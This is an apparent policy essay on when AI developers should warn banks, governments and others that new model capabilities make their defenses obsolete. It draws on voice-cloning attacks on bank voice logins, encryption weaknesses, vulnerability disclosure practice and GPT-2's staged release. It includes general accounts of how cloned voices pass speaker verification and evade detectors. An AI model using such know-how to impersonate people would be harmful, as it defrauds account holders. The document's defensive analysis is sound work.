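# When AI developers should warn others that their defenses are becoming obsolete

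## How a new AI capability makes a defense obsolete, and how much warning is needed

A new AI model can defeat a security measure that banks, governments or utilities rely on, and the company that built the model often knows this before they do. Some banks in the United States and Europe, for example, let callers prove who they are by speaking a set phrase, which software compares with an earlier recording of the customer. In Vice's *How I broke into a bank account with an AI generated voice*, the journalist Joseph Cox described playing such a system a synthetic copy of his own voice. The bank asked only for a date of birth and the phrase "my voice is my password", which the copy spoke, and then gave access to the account, including its balance and recent transfers. The bank was Lloyds, and Cox had made the copy in early 2023 by uploading five minutes of speech to a free service from ElevenLabs,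 according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*.

The bank's software worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that few people could copy a voice. By 2023, anyone with a recording and an internet connection could. A defense is obsolete when it no longer works against an attacker who has a new capability and can't be repaired, so its owner has to replace it.

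Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models before release, so they are well placed to notice early when a defense fails. An advance warning reaches the people who rely on the defense before attackers have the capability. How early it must come depends largely on how long the defense takes to repair or replace, which varies greatly between software, identity checks and encryption.

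### Three kinds of defense

Software flaws are usually the quickest to deal with. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives three reasons: programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. A model that finds a thousand flaws may overwhelm the people who patch them, but they can still fix each one without changing the rest of the program.

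However, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) pointed out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that operators of critical infrastructure often cannot install patches in time. Their systems may have to run without a break, or depend on old software whose maker has gone out of business. A water plant may run for years with a flaw that would be fixed in a web browser within days.

Voice logins, face recognition and scanned identity documents count as proof only while a convincing fake is hard to make. When a voice login fails because fakes have become easy, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The US standards agency NIST explains how the matching works in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for login systems. Two recordings of one person never match exactly, so the software measures how similar they are and accepts anything above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out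 more impostors but also more genuine customers. NIST requires that a biometric system wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, but that limit applies only to impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate impersonation in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They set a speaker-verification model to the same error rate of one in 10,000, then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The model accepted the clones in 43%, 56% or 83% of attempts, depending on the program. A threshold strict enough to reject the better clones would also reject many real customers, because the clones' average similarity scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, and genuine recordings of the same speaker typically score between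 0.6 and 0.8.

The team tested a research model rather than a bank's own product, so the percentages may not carry over to any particular call center, but the basic result probably does. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) cites independent audits in which synthetic speech from easily available tools got past systems that banks were using.

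The obvious fix is to add a second program that detects synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues tested this too, using the setting at which a detector is equally likely to accept a fake and to reject a real person. The best detector had an error rate of 0.83% against clones from the three programs it was trained on, but 24.84% against eight newer speech systems. A bank using that detector at that setting would turn away a quarter of its genuine callers and still admit a quarter of the fakes. The second test used only 326 recordings, but the same problem affects detectors generally, because new ways of synthesizing speech appear every month and retraining a detector takes months or years. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers can train their own systems against a detector until the fakes get through.

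NIST's guidelines forbid using voice recognition to log in, and OpenAI advised phasing out voice checks for bank accounts when it previewed a voice-cloning model. NIST still allows face recognition, provided the system also tests for fakes and the user has a physical device such as a security key. NIST notes that voices and faces aren't secret, since strangers can often find both online. Customers also can't replace a copied voice the way they can replace a leaked password.

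Some defenses that new AI capabilities make obsolete are habits rather than products, so nobody can send out an update to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who telephoned a company in the synthetic voice of its chief executive, exploiting the habit of recognizing people by their voices.

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the factors of a very large number. If someone discovers a fast method, every product that depends on the problem becomes weak at once, however carefully it was programmed. Longer keys may make up for a slight weakness, but a serious one forces a move to a different problem, and both ends of each connection have to adopt the new method before either can drop the old one. Many organizations have already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer encryption and signature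 methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, which adds a second reason to move.

Locksmiths faced the same difficulty in 2003, in a case Shevlane and Dafoe recount. A researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to remove the master-key system from every building in the world that used one.

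### The timing condition

The standard way to reason about defenses that are slow to replace comes from quantum computing. A large quantum computer would break much of today's encryption. Nobody has built one yet, but changing the encryption will take years. In *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (2015), the cryptography researcher Michele Mosca compared the machine to a universal lock pick and wrote that people who knew one was coming would change their locks before burglars had it.

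The rule that carries Mosca's name goes back to Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the change of encryption takes, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. As *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) restates the rule, the owner of the data has to act when

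x + y > z

For AI the clock starts on the day a developer discovers that its model can defeat some defense. Three lengths of time then matter. The delay *d* runs from the discovery to the warning. The migration time *m* is what an organization needs to replace or repair the defense. The head start *h* runs from the discovery to the moment attackers have the capability too. Defenders finish in time only if

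d + m ≤ h

This is an adaptation of Mosca's inequality, and the main addition is *d*. Progress toward a quantum computer is largely public, so data owners can follow it themselves. Only the developer knows what an unreleased model can do, so defenders have no reason to begin until the developer warns them. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat quantum computers pose to the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum, suggests how much a late start can matter. It also counts both the time before migration begins and the migration itself. In the scenarios where migration started in 2026, both networks finished between about 2029 and 2031, well before a quantum computer arrived in 2035. The only scenario that failed combined a start delayed until about 2033 with a quantum computer that arrived early.

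The head start is the hardest of the three to know. It ends when the developer releases the model without effective safeguards, when someone steals or leaks it, or when a rival builds an equally capable one, whichever happens first. Of these events, the developer controls only the release. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes much the same interval as an "adaptation buffer", and argues that it always runs out, because the cost of matching a given level of AI performance falls quickly once someone reaches it. According to Toner, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

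Two examples show how differently the condition can turn out. The figures are illustrative, and both assume a head start of nine months.

In the first, a model finds a flaw in a widely used program. The developer takes half a month to confirm the flaw and report it (*d* = 0.5), and the program's maker and its users need a month to write and install a patch (*m* = 1). The total is 1.5 months, which leaves the defenders 7.5 months to spare.

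In the second, a model can clone any voice well enough to pass a bank's telephone check. The developer spends two months deciding what to say and telling the banks (*d* = 2). The banks need 18 months (*m* = 18) to choose another login method, buy it, retrain their call centers and re-enroll every customer. The total is 20 months, so the banks finish 11 months too late. Until then, an attacker can pass as any customer whose voice has been recorded.

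Encrypted data needs one more term. An attacker can copy encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once the means exist. Suppose the data must stay secret for a time *s*. The last message under the old encryption goes out when the migration ends, at *d* + *m*, and has to stay secret until *s* + *d* + *m*. The condition becomes

s + d + m ≤ h

For a login, *s* is zero, because a recording of last year's phone call is useless to an attacker once the bank has changed its system. For medical files or diplomatic cables, *s* may be decades, and the condition fails however quickly people act. If *s* is ten years and *h* is nine months, then even if the warning and the migration were instant, attackers would be able to read the messages they had already copied. A warning is still worth giving, because if it makes the migration finish a month earlier, the new encryption protects an extra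 month's worth of messages.

The inequality shows only whether a bank would finish late, not how late. A bank that finishes a week late is in a very different position from one that finishes 11 months late, so the overshoot, *d* + *m* − *h*, is more useful.

### Why a developer has to warn on a forecast

If a developer says nothing until the day it releases the model, and attackers can use the capability from that day, then *d* equals *h* and the defenders are exposed for their whole migration time. That is one month for the software patch, which is bad but tolerable, and a year and a half for the voice login.

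Even if the developer in the second example had warned the banks on the day of its discovery, they would have finished nine months late. The latest safe time for a warning is *h* − *m*, which here is minus nine months, or nine months before the developer knew that its model could do the job. The developer could hold the model back for longer, which Toner counts as one of two ways to lengthen the buffer, but this works only while no rival catches up and no one steals the model. Toner's other way is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier by testing existing models. When a defense is slow to replace, the developer therefore has to warn others when it expects a capability, before it has one.

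Such warnings will sometimes be wrong, and the acceptable error rate depends on how the loss compares with the cost of replacing the defense. Let *p* be the probability that attackers get the capability before a replacement started later would be finished, *L* the loss that starting now would prevent, and *C* the cost of the replacement. Replacing the defense now is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the loss would be ten times the cost, a warning is justified when *p* is more than one in ten. About nine in ten warnings given near that threshold will turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting to be sure would be a worse mistake.

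*GAUGE* (2026), a mathematical framework for measuring the security of encryption, reaches a similar result more formally. In this framework, the best policy is to migrate once the probability of an attack passes a threshold. When the dates are certain, this rule reduces to Mosca's inequality. Any published deadline for changing encryption therefore contains a judgment about probabilities, stated or not.

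Organizations that have acted on a false alarm may be slower to act on the next warning. Haste can also leave them with weaker defenses. Kamel and colleagues note that when voice systems lock out genuine customers, banks typically fall back on PINs and security questions, the weak methods that voice checks were meant to replace. A false alarm does the least harm when the replacement is worth having anyway. A bank that replaces voice login with a security key because of a mistaken forecast still ends up with a better login.

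### Four questions for every case

The timing condition determines how early a developer should warn others. For each warning, the developer must also decide whom to tell, how much detail to give, and what help to offer.

Whom a developer should warn depends on who can act. A warning about a flaw in a program should obviously go to the program's maker, who can fix it for everyone. No one is in charge of voice login across the thousands of banks that use it, and warning them all is close to making a public announcement. Some developers choose a smaller group and set up a restricted access program, which gives vetted defenders a powerful model that the public does not have. Organizations outside the program get no such help.

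In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps, by size, function or group of users, so that others can study it and prepare. This gives them more time before the full capability is widely available, as long as nobody else releases an equivalent model.

Security researchers have long followed a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it after an agreed period. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret. Sharing details this way suits software because a programmer cannot fix a flaw without knowing exactly where it is. But a bank can drop voice login without learning how voice cloning works, and instructions for cloning would mainly help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a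 discovery but could not have made it themselves. Yet too little detail also does harm. The encryption warnings of December 2026 did not name the affected methods, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, described the "increasingly dire speculation" that resulted.

Help matters because it shortens *m*, the largest term in the slow cases. It can be money, engineers, free use of the model, or a tested replacement. Defenders can also do some of the work before any warning comes. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends this for encryption. Agility here means being able to swap one encryption method for another without rebuilding the system around it. Voice login can't be swapped out as easily, because a bank that switches it off still needs some way to recognize a customer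 who has no smartphone and has forgotten the PIN.

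## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure: what security researchers already do

Security researchers have decades of practice at warning people about a weakness without revealing it to attackers. Most now follow some version of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software, usually with instructions for reproducing it. The maintainers confirm the flaw and work out which versions have it. Both sides keep it secret under an embargo while the maintainers write and test a patch. When the patch is out, the maintainers publish an advisory so that users know what to install and why, and the flaw gets a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

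A researcher who gets no reply from a maintainer can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and then try to reach the vendor. CERT/CC hosted the main online platform for this work until September 2026, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced it with one that CISA runs, as French reported in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026).

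Most policies also set a date on which the researcher will publish even if no patch exists. Without this deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

### The deadlines and the reasons for them

CERT/CC (2000) set its deadline for publishing a vulnerability at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, and still uses that deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet, and that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. CERT/CC doesn't wait until a fix is ready because researchers who see no responsible way to publish often go public on their own to pressure the vendor. It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

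Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, has long given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date (Project Zero, 2019), but many fixes took over six months and some never came. These delays mattered because attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers.

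AI has made that kind of rediscovery more likely, and Project Zero is shortening its disclosure deadline as a result. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announces that the deadline will drop from 90 days after a report to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Until then it stays at 90 days, but Project Zero no longer allows an extra month for a patch to be distributed and installed. A flaw patched on day 83 became public on day 113 under the earlier *90+30 policy*, and would now become public on day 90. Silvanovich argues that the extra month gave users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

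Project Zero chose a gradual schedule because vendors it consulted didn't want the change to come all at once. They worried that attackers would get details of unfixed flaws while companies were still speeding up their repairs. They also expected engineers to fix flaws that had a deadline before more serious ones that didn't, and some vendors might stop trying to meet a limit they thought impossible.

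### Do deadlines work?

Supporters of full disclosure want researchers to publish flaws at once, so that users can protect themselves and vendors have to act. Opponents want researchers to wait until there is a fix, because publishing earlier shows attackers what to exploit. CERT/CC's 45-day rule was a compromise. Security trainer Alan Paller criticized it early on, telling Government Technology that waiting 45 days for a vendor's fix would help attackers, who don't need that long. He also conceded that the center could hardly satisfy both sides.

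In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested the claim that publishing a flaw makes vendors patch it sooner. Using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, they estimated that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies.

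This is good evidence that publicity speeds up patching, but less direct evidence about deadlines, which work mostly through the threat of publicity. Publication dates also aren't random. If a coordinator tends to publish when it knows a patch is close, some of the apparent effect comes from that timing and not from publicity.

Project Zero's records give more direct evidence about deadlines. Between February 2015 and July 2025, 1,927 of its reports were either fixed or passed their deadline unfixed. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day extension, and the team published the remaining 60 without a patch. About one flaw in eight was fixed in the two weeks after the 90-day deadline, which strongly suggests that vendors were working to a date. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

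There was no comparison group, and Project Zero picked those two vendors as success stories. It also acknowledged that some companies prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other researchers' findings. Still, the figures and the Arora study both suggest that deadlines speed up patching, and I know of no comparable evidence that vendors patch faster without them.

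Publishing also carries a risk, which depends on how quickly attackers can use what they read. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang recorded attacks on decoy computers and found that when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks on it spiked and then slowly declined. Project Zero used to argue that its publications added little danger, because each report usually covered one step of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find flaws without help. That argument is weaker now that a language model can build much of the rest.

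### Spectre and Meltdown: large customers heard first

Disclosure deadlines determine when the public learns of a flaw, but not who is told before then. In 2017 researchers discovered that programs could read data they weren't allowed to access by exploiting how modern processors guess which instructions will come next. The flaws, named Spectre and Meltdown, affected most computers in use. Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and extended its usual 90-day deadline. The flaws became public after 216 days, on January 3, 2018, when press reports forced the companies to publish six days earlier than planned.

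During those seven months the chip designers worked with Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba also learned of the flaws early. Joyent, a smaller American cloud provider, got no early notice. The developers of the FreeBSD operating system heard about the flaws only in late December.

Intel did not tell US cybersecurity officials about the flaws before the news broke. In letters to Congress, which Reuters reported in February 2018, it confirmed this and said it had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had left the decision to the chip designers. Companies may have reason to hesitate before telling a government, since intelligence agencies may want to use a flaw themselves, and the United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws its agencies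 reveal. But nobody told CERT/CC either, even though its job is to advise everyone else. It first advised the public to replace the processor, but soon changed this to installing updates.

The delay *d* in the timing condition was short for Microsoft but as long as the head start for Joyent, so Joyent's engineers began work on the day attackers could read about the flaws.

Project Zero normally refuses to send vulnerability reports to organizations that a flaw affects, and asks vendors not to pass them on unnecessarily, because it has seen embargo groups leak information, delay patches and admit members inconsistently. CERT/CC is more willing to share. It tells trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, and may also tell critical infrastructure sites that it thinks are at risk.

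Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publish the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but not the details of the flaw. The notices were meant to warn companies that build products from other companies' parts, which often take months to pass on a fix. A typical entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list from October 2026 names Apple and "Image Frameworks", with two dates. An attacker learns almost nothing from that, but a phone maker that sees its chip supplier on the list can set aside engineers for an update.

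### ROCA: Estonia's identity cards

In the ROCA case, the company that received the report, the German chip maker Infineon, could not protect the people who relied on its product. Infineon had used a shortcut for generating encryption keys on its security chips. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that the shortcut left a pattern in the keys, which let anyone with a public key, which is meant to be shared, calculate the matching private key. The researchers estimated that breaking a key of the length used on Estonia's identity cards would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing.

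The researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, told Infineon about the flaw at the start of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained the chips. Estonians used these cards to sign contracts, reach government services and vote online. Estonia's Information System Authority says it learned of the flaw from researchers on August 30, almost seven months after Infineon did and 47 days before the flaw became public on October 16.

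The chips in Estonia's cards could also run a different kind of encryption that the flaw didn't affect, so the government could switch the cards over remotely instead of printing new ones. But the update wasn't ready for general use until around the end of October, and on November 3 the government suspended the certificates of cards that had not received it. Holders had until the end of March 2018 to update.

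Infineon could correct the method for future chips, but only Estonia could organize new keys for cards already issued. The eight-month embargo would have given the government time to prepare the switch if it had learned of the flaw in February, but nearly all of that time had passed before the authority could start. A disclosure policy based only on the manufacturer's repair time leaves out the time others need to protect products already in use.

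### What AI developers have promised

Frontier developers now find flaws in other people's software, and two have published rules for reporting them. OpenAI began without a disclosure deadline because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which might take longer to fix properly (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), reports start out private, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. It can publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the maintainer doesn't respond or act diligently, or if it considers publication essential to protect the public. It can also tell agencies such as CISA. This leaves OpenAI much discretion and gives maintainers no date by which to expect publication.

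OpenAI introduced a more detailed procedure in October 2026, after spending two months helping to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif found one flaw with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes the procedure OpenAI drew from this experience. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it. Selected organizations then get time to prepare, for example by writing filters that block an attack before it reaches a website. Governments come next, then a wider group of distributors and operators. After the patch is public, the team keeps helping those who have to install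 it.

OpenAI proposed choosing the early recipients by their role in protecting others, the time they need to act and their ability to keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision. Under these criteria, Estonia would have had a strong claim to hear about ROCA early, and Joyent at least an arguable claim to hear about Spectre early. OpenAI has not yet decided how long the whole process should last and has asked maintainers and operators for their views.

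For most of 2026, Anthropic's policy set a fixed deadline of 90 days, like Project Zero's. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut this to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, for reports made on or after January 1, 2027. The company made the change because models can now help write fixes and a bug that one model finds is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Project Zero has abandoned this kind of waiting period because it considers it useless as protection.

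Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress, and sets a seven-day limit if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic promises to have a person check each report, to include a possible patch where it can, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings.

Keeping to the deadlines has been harder. In mid-2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. By its own count, it had by then reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629. A deadline that the reporter doesn't enforce puts little pressure on anyone, but enforcing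 this one would have meant publishing many unpatched flaws at once. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust.

### How much of this works for an AI capability

Coordinated disclosure suits a bug in PHP because the bug is in specific lines of code, a known group of people can change them, and websites can install the fix fairly quickly. None of this is true of voice login at banks. Spectre and ROCA fall somewhere in between, because each was an identifiable flaw but many organizations had to help fix it. In both cases, the warning did not reach some of those organizations in time.

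The greatest difference is in whom the deadline must constrain. Project Zero is an outsider putting pressure on a vendor, which can avoid embarrassment by shipping a patch. A frontier developer that warns about its own model controls the event most likely to arm attackers, the model's release. Publishing a warning after 90 days doesn't help a bank if the developer releases the model on day 30. A useful deadline for capabilities would therefore have to bind the developer by setting a minimum time between the warning and the release, though a rival or a thief could still cut that time short.

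The embargo is also harder to copy, because thousands of banks can't keep a secret. If the developer tells only some of them, it should already have written criteria for choosing which, as OpenAI now has for software flaws. Otherwise its largest customers are likely to hear first. It should also let recipients pass on urgent warnings. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms for partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted access program for defenders, amid pressure from lawmakers. One of them, Representative Josh Gottheimer, had objected to contracts that stop companies from warning others about urgent risks.

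Since banks can drop voice login without knowing how the cloning works, a short public notice like Project Zero's may be enough. It could name the type of defense and the date by which people should stop trusting it. Such a notice works best when it gives attackers few new clues. Everyone assumes that Apple's software contains bugs, and criminals already know that voices can be copied. News that a model has weakened a particular encryption method is more revealing, because other researchers, including hostile ones, would learn from it that the problem is worth attacking. OpenAI has similarly cautioned that even limited details about software can expose a flaw.

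A coordinator would be useful too, but CERT/CC's contacts are mainly with technology vendors. A warning about voice login would need a coordinator that can reach banks, such as a financial regulator. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes a process for AI developers to tell each other about serious risks and ways to reduce them. That could help a rival add safeguards before releasing a similar model, but the banks would still not know they had to replace anything.

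Disclosure deadlines for software are getting shorter because other people now find the same flaws sooner, which shortens the head start *h* in the timing condition. Software defenders can respond by patching faster. A bank replacing voice login can't speed up nearly as much, so it needs an earlier warning. Existing policies partly account for slow repairs. CERT/CC allows extra time for changes to standards, and Anthropic negotiates a schedule with the vendor when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or a technical specification. But under both policies, the time allowed for repairs begins only after someone has found the flaw.

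## Staged releases of text and image models, from GPT-2 to forged documents

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage a user gave it, and warned of ways people might misuse it. It released the full model nine months later, in November. OpenAI reported on that period in unusual detail, so it is good evidence of what a staged release can achieve.

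In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that GPT-2 could be used for misleading news articles, online impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing messages. It published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", an idea borrowed from computer security and biotechnology.

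The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Larger versions generally wrote more coherently, so OpenAI released four sizes from smallest to largest and studied each before releasing the next.

| 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large set of sample texts from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
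| August | 774 million | A report on misuse, and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says OpenAI hoped the delay would give researchers a chance to reduce misuse and the public time to become more suspicious of what they read. These hopes are reasonable, but they don't specify what any particular organization should do before November.

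### What the nine months revealed about misuse and detection

OpenAI shared the larger GPT-2 models with four research groups before releasing them. Cornell University studied how easily people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognize GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further on a specialized subject.

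Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news stories that GPT-2 had written from the opening of a real New York Times article. When the researchers picked the most readable stories, people found those from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the real articles. OpenAI reported in November that in a second study, where no one picked the best stories, readers' average credibility scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for the three models, from smallest to largest. Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

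OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest model. This is reasonable for the final step, but a staged release tends to make every step look small, because the developer compares each model with one that is already public.

The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. When they tested an existing detector, GROVER, on the results, it missed most of the machine-written text but almost never flagged human writing. So if GROVER flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a group of accounts, an investigator would have good reason to suspect the rest.

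OpenAI also built its own detectors. The simple one from May identified the full model's unrestricted output with 74% accuracy, in a test where guessing would score 50%. The November detector reached about 95%. But OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If people write a million genuine posts a day on a social network, a detector that misclassifies 5% of them would flag 50,000 a day as fake, and one that is 99.9% accurate would still flag 1,000.

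Attackers could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 further. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detection methods fell from about 84% to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues therefore advised websites to look at more than the text, for example at how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address. Large platforms were already doing this to catch spam written by people, so they had the most dependable defense against GPT-2 before OpenAI announced it.

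During the delay, OpenAI monitored public forums where people had previously organized disinformation and harassment. It found no code for large-scale misuse, but it did find some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical knowledge. That talk had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of it. They acknowledged that the monitoring would miss skilled criminals and governments, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring is therefore decent evidence about amateurs, but very weak evidence about anyone else.

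OpenAI did consider warning potential victims. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that if the company found real misuse, it would have to alert "affected stakeholders" and work out a plan with them. They considered how to give such notices an open question. But a warning issued only after misuse is found comes too late, because attackers already have the capability.

### Other people rebuilt the model

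OpenAI's February announcement of GPT-2 acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. The next day, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that successfully copying the model would cost up to about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet released a full-size model. Some developers were similarly cautious. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built GROVER, released their own models in stages, and Hugging Face decided not to publish some of its models.

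Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Little turned out to be at stake, because the copy was much worse than the original, as Leahy reported in an *Addendum* to the announcement. On one standard test of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better, the copy scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67.

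Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had more success. They had never worked on language models before, but reused GROVER's code and trained a full-size copy of GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They released it for anyone to download after OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter model but before it released the largest. On most tests the copy predicted text about as well as the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that defenders needed such models because language models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They also said they had tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators for technical details, without success.

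OpenAI's head start on GPT-2 ended when the Brown copy became public. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released even larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The last part of the delay tested the procedure but protected hardly anyone.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies than an ordinary release would have, partly because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*). Nobody can check this, and copying cost so little that the head start would have ended before long anyway. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 five years later.

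### Had OpenAI exaggerated the danger?

In February 2019, some language researchers suspected OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 to get attention, since it was mainly a larger version of a model the company had already published. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model's results before any researchers he knew of could. The embargo gave reporters time to write articles, whereas embargoes in vulnerability disclosure give engineers time to write a patch. Many of the reporters' headlines called the model too dangerous to release.

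The most developed argument for releasing GPT-2 was Zhang's (2019) *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. Zhang pointed out that in OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about talking unicorns, the animals are named after their distinctive horn but have four horns. Zhang thought none of the published samples was good enough for an attacker to use directly.

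More broadly, Zhang argued that hiding the recipe for a weapon may protect people, but a fake is much less effective when everyone knows that fakes are possible. Photoshop could have been a disaster in a society that trusted every photograph, but people learned to doubt pictures. Zhang concluded that the best protection against machine-written text was to show as many people as possible what the technology could do. If OpenAI still wanted to delay release, the delay should be short and end on a date announced in advance.

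A fixed date would have helped people plan, as it does with software flaws. Readers in the Cornell study forgave errors in stories that sounded plausible, which makes Zhang's faith in public awareness harder to share. Public awareness also doesn't improve automatic checks. Even if a bank's customers have read about fakes, someone still has to replace the bank's software or change its rules.

OpenAI replied that it was testing a norm. It had said in the original announcement that it was not sure the decision was right, but that AI researchers would eventually need a way to decide what to publish. Its representatives later explained that they were more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2 itself. This is a sensible defense of the experiment, but it makes the warning less useful, because someone running an email service in 2019 would have wanted to know whether to expect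 a flood of convincing phishing messages that year or in five years.

Howard saw merit in both positions. Releasing a powerful model without notice would be like publishing a zero-day, a software flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. But a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford to train its own copy, while many of its targets could not, so withholding the model might delay the defense more than the attack.

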